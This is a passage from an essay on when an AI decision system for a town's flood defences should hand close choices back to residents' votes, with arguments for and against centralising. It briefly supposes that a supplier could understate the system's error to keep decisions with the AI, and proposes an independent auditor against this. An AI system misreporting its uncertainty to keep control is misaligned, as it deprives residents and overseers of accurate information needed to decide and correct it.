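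More data can't settle how much weight the harbour should have, and any weight above 1.1 would put the wall ahead. The system should therefore also hand back a decision when weights the council considers reasonable lead to different choices.

When the result is close, residents should choose because little is lost by respecting their right to decide, even though they may know no more than the system about which option is better. On the best available estimates, choosing the wall instead of drains would lose the town £16,000. The ballot should include only the options that are too close to separate. That excludes the refund, which is 1,200 behind drains, well outside the error, but would win a three-way vote on first choices.

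An independent auditor should calculate the error, because a supplier could understate it to keep decisions with the system. People who expect to win a vote also have a reason to make the result look close. The rule doesn't give the AI a right to make the decisions it keeps, such as a decision to build the wall against the majority's wishes when a surge is certain.

### The case for centralising anyway

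Giving people more control can take a long time. In the early 2000s, critics argued that the US system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. Patients, doctors and others took part in repeated consultations, which produced a widely praised formula that weighs ten factors. But the process took 20 years, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes, and patients needed kidneys throughout. Some decisions can't wait an hour. If the town had floodgates and a surge warning came at night, there would be no time for a vote. That is a good reason to let a system close the gates under rules the council has already approved, but planning a sea wall takes long enough for residents to discuss it.

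Local control also works badly when the effects cross a local border. Even if the new drains harmed the village downstream so much that the wall became the better choice overall, the villagers would have no vote in the town. A system covering the whole county could consider their interests, but so could an elected county council. The argument therefore supports deciding at a higher level more than it supports letting an AI decide. A system for a larger area would also be further from the local knowledge that Hayek thought planners lacked.

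The strongest argument for centralising is that it can protect a minority whose neighbours would outvote it, as it would protect the harbour if a surge were certain. But that protection depends on how many people are in danger. If the harbour had 97 residents instead of 200, drains would win by 2,274 to 2,260, and the system would leave those 97 people exposed to the same flood. A legal right to a minimum level of flood protection, which a resident could enforce in court, would protect them too.
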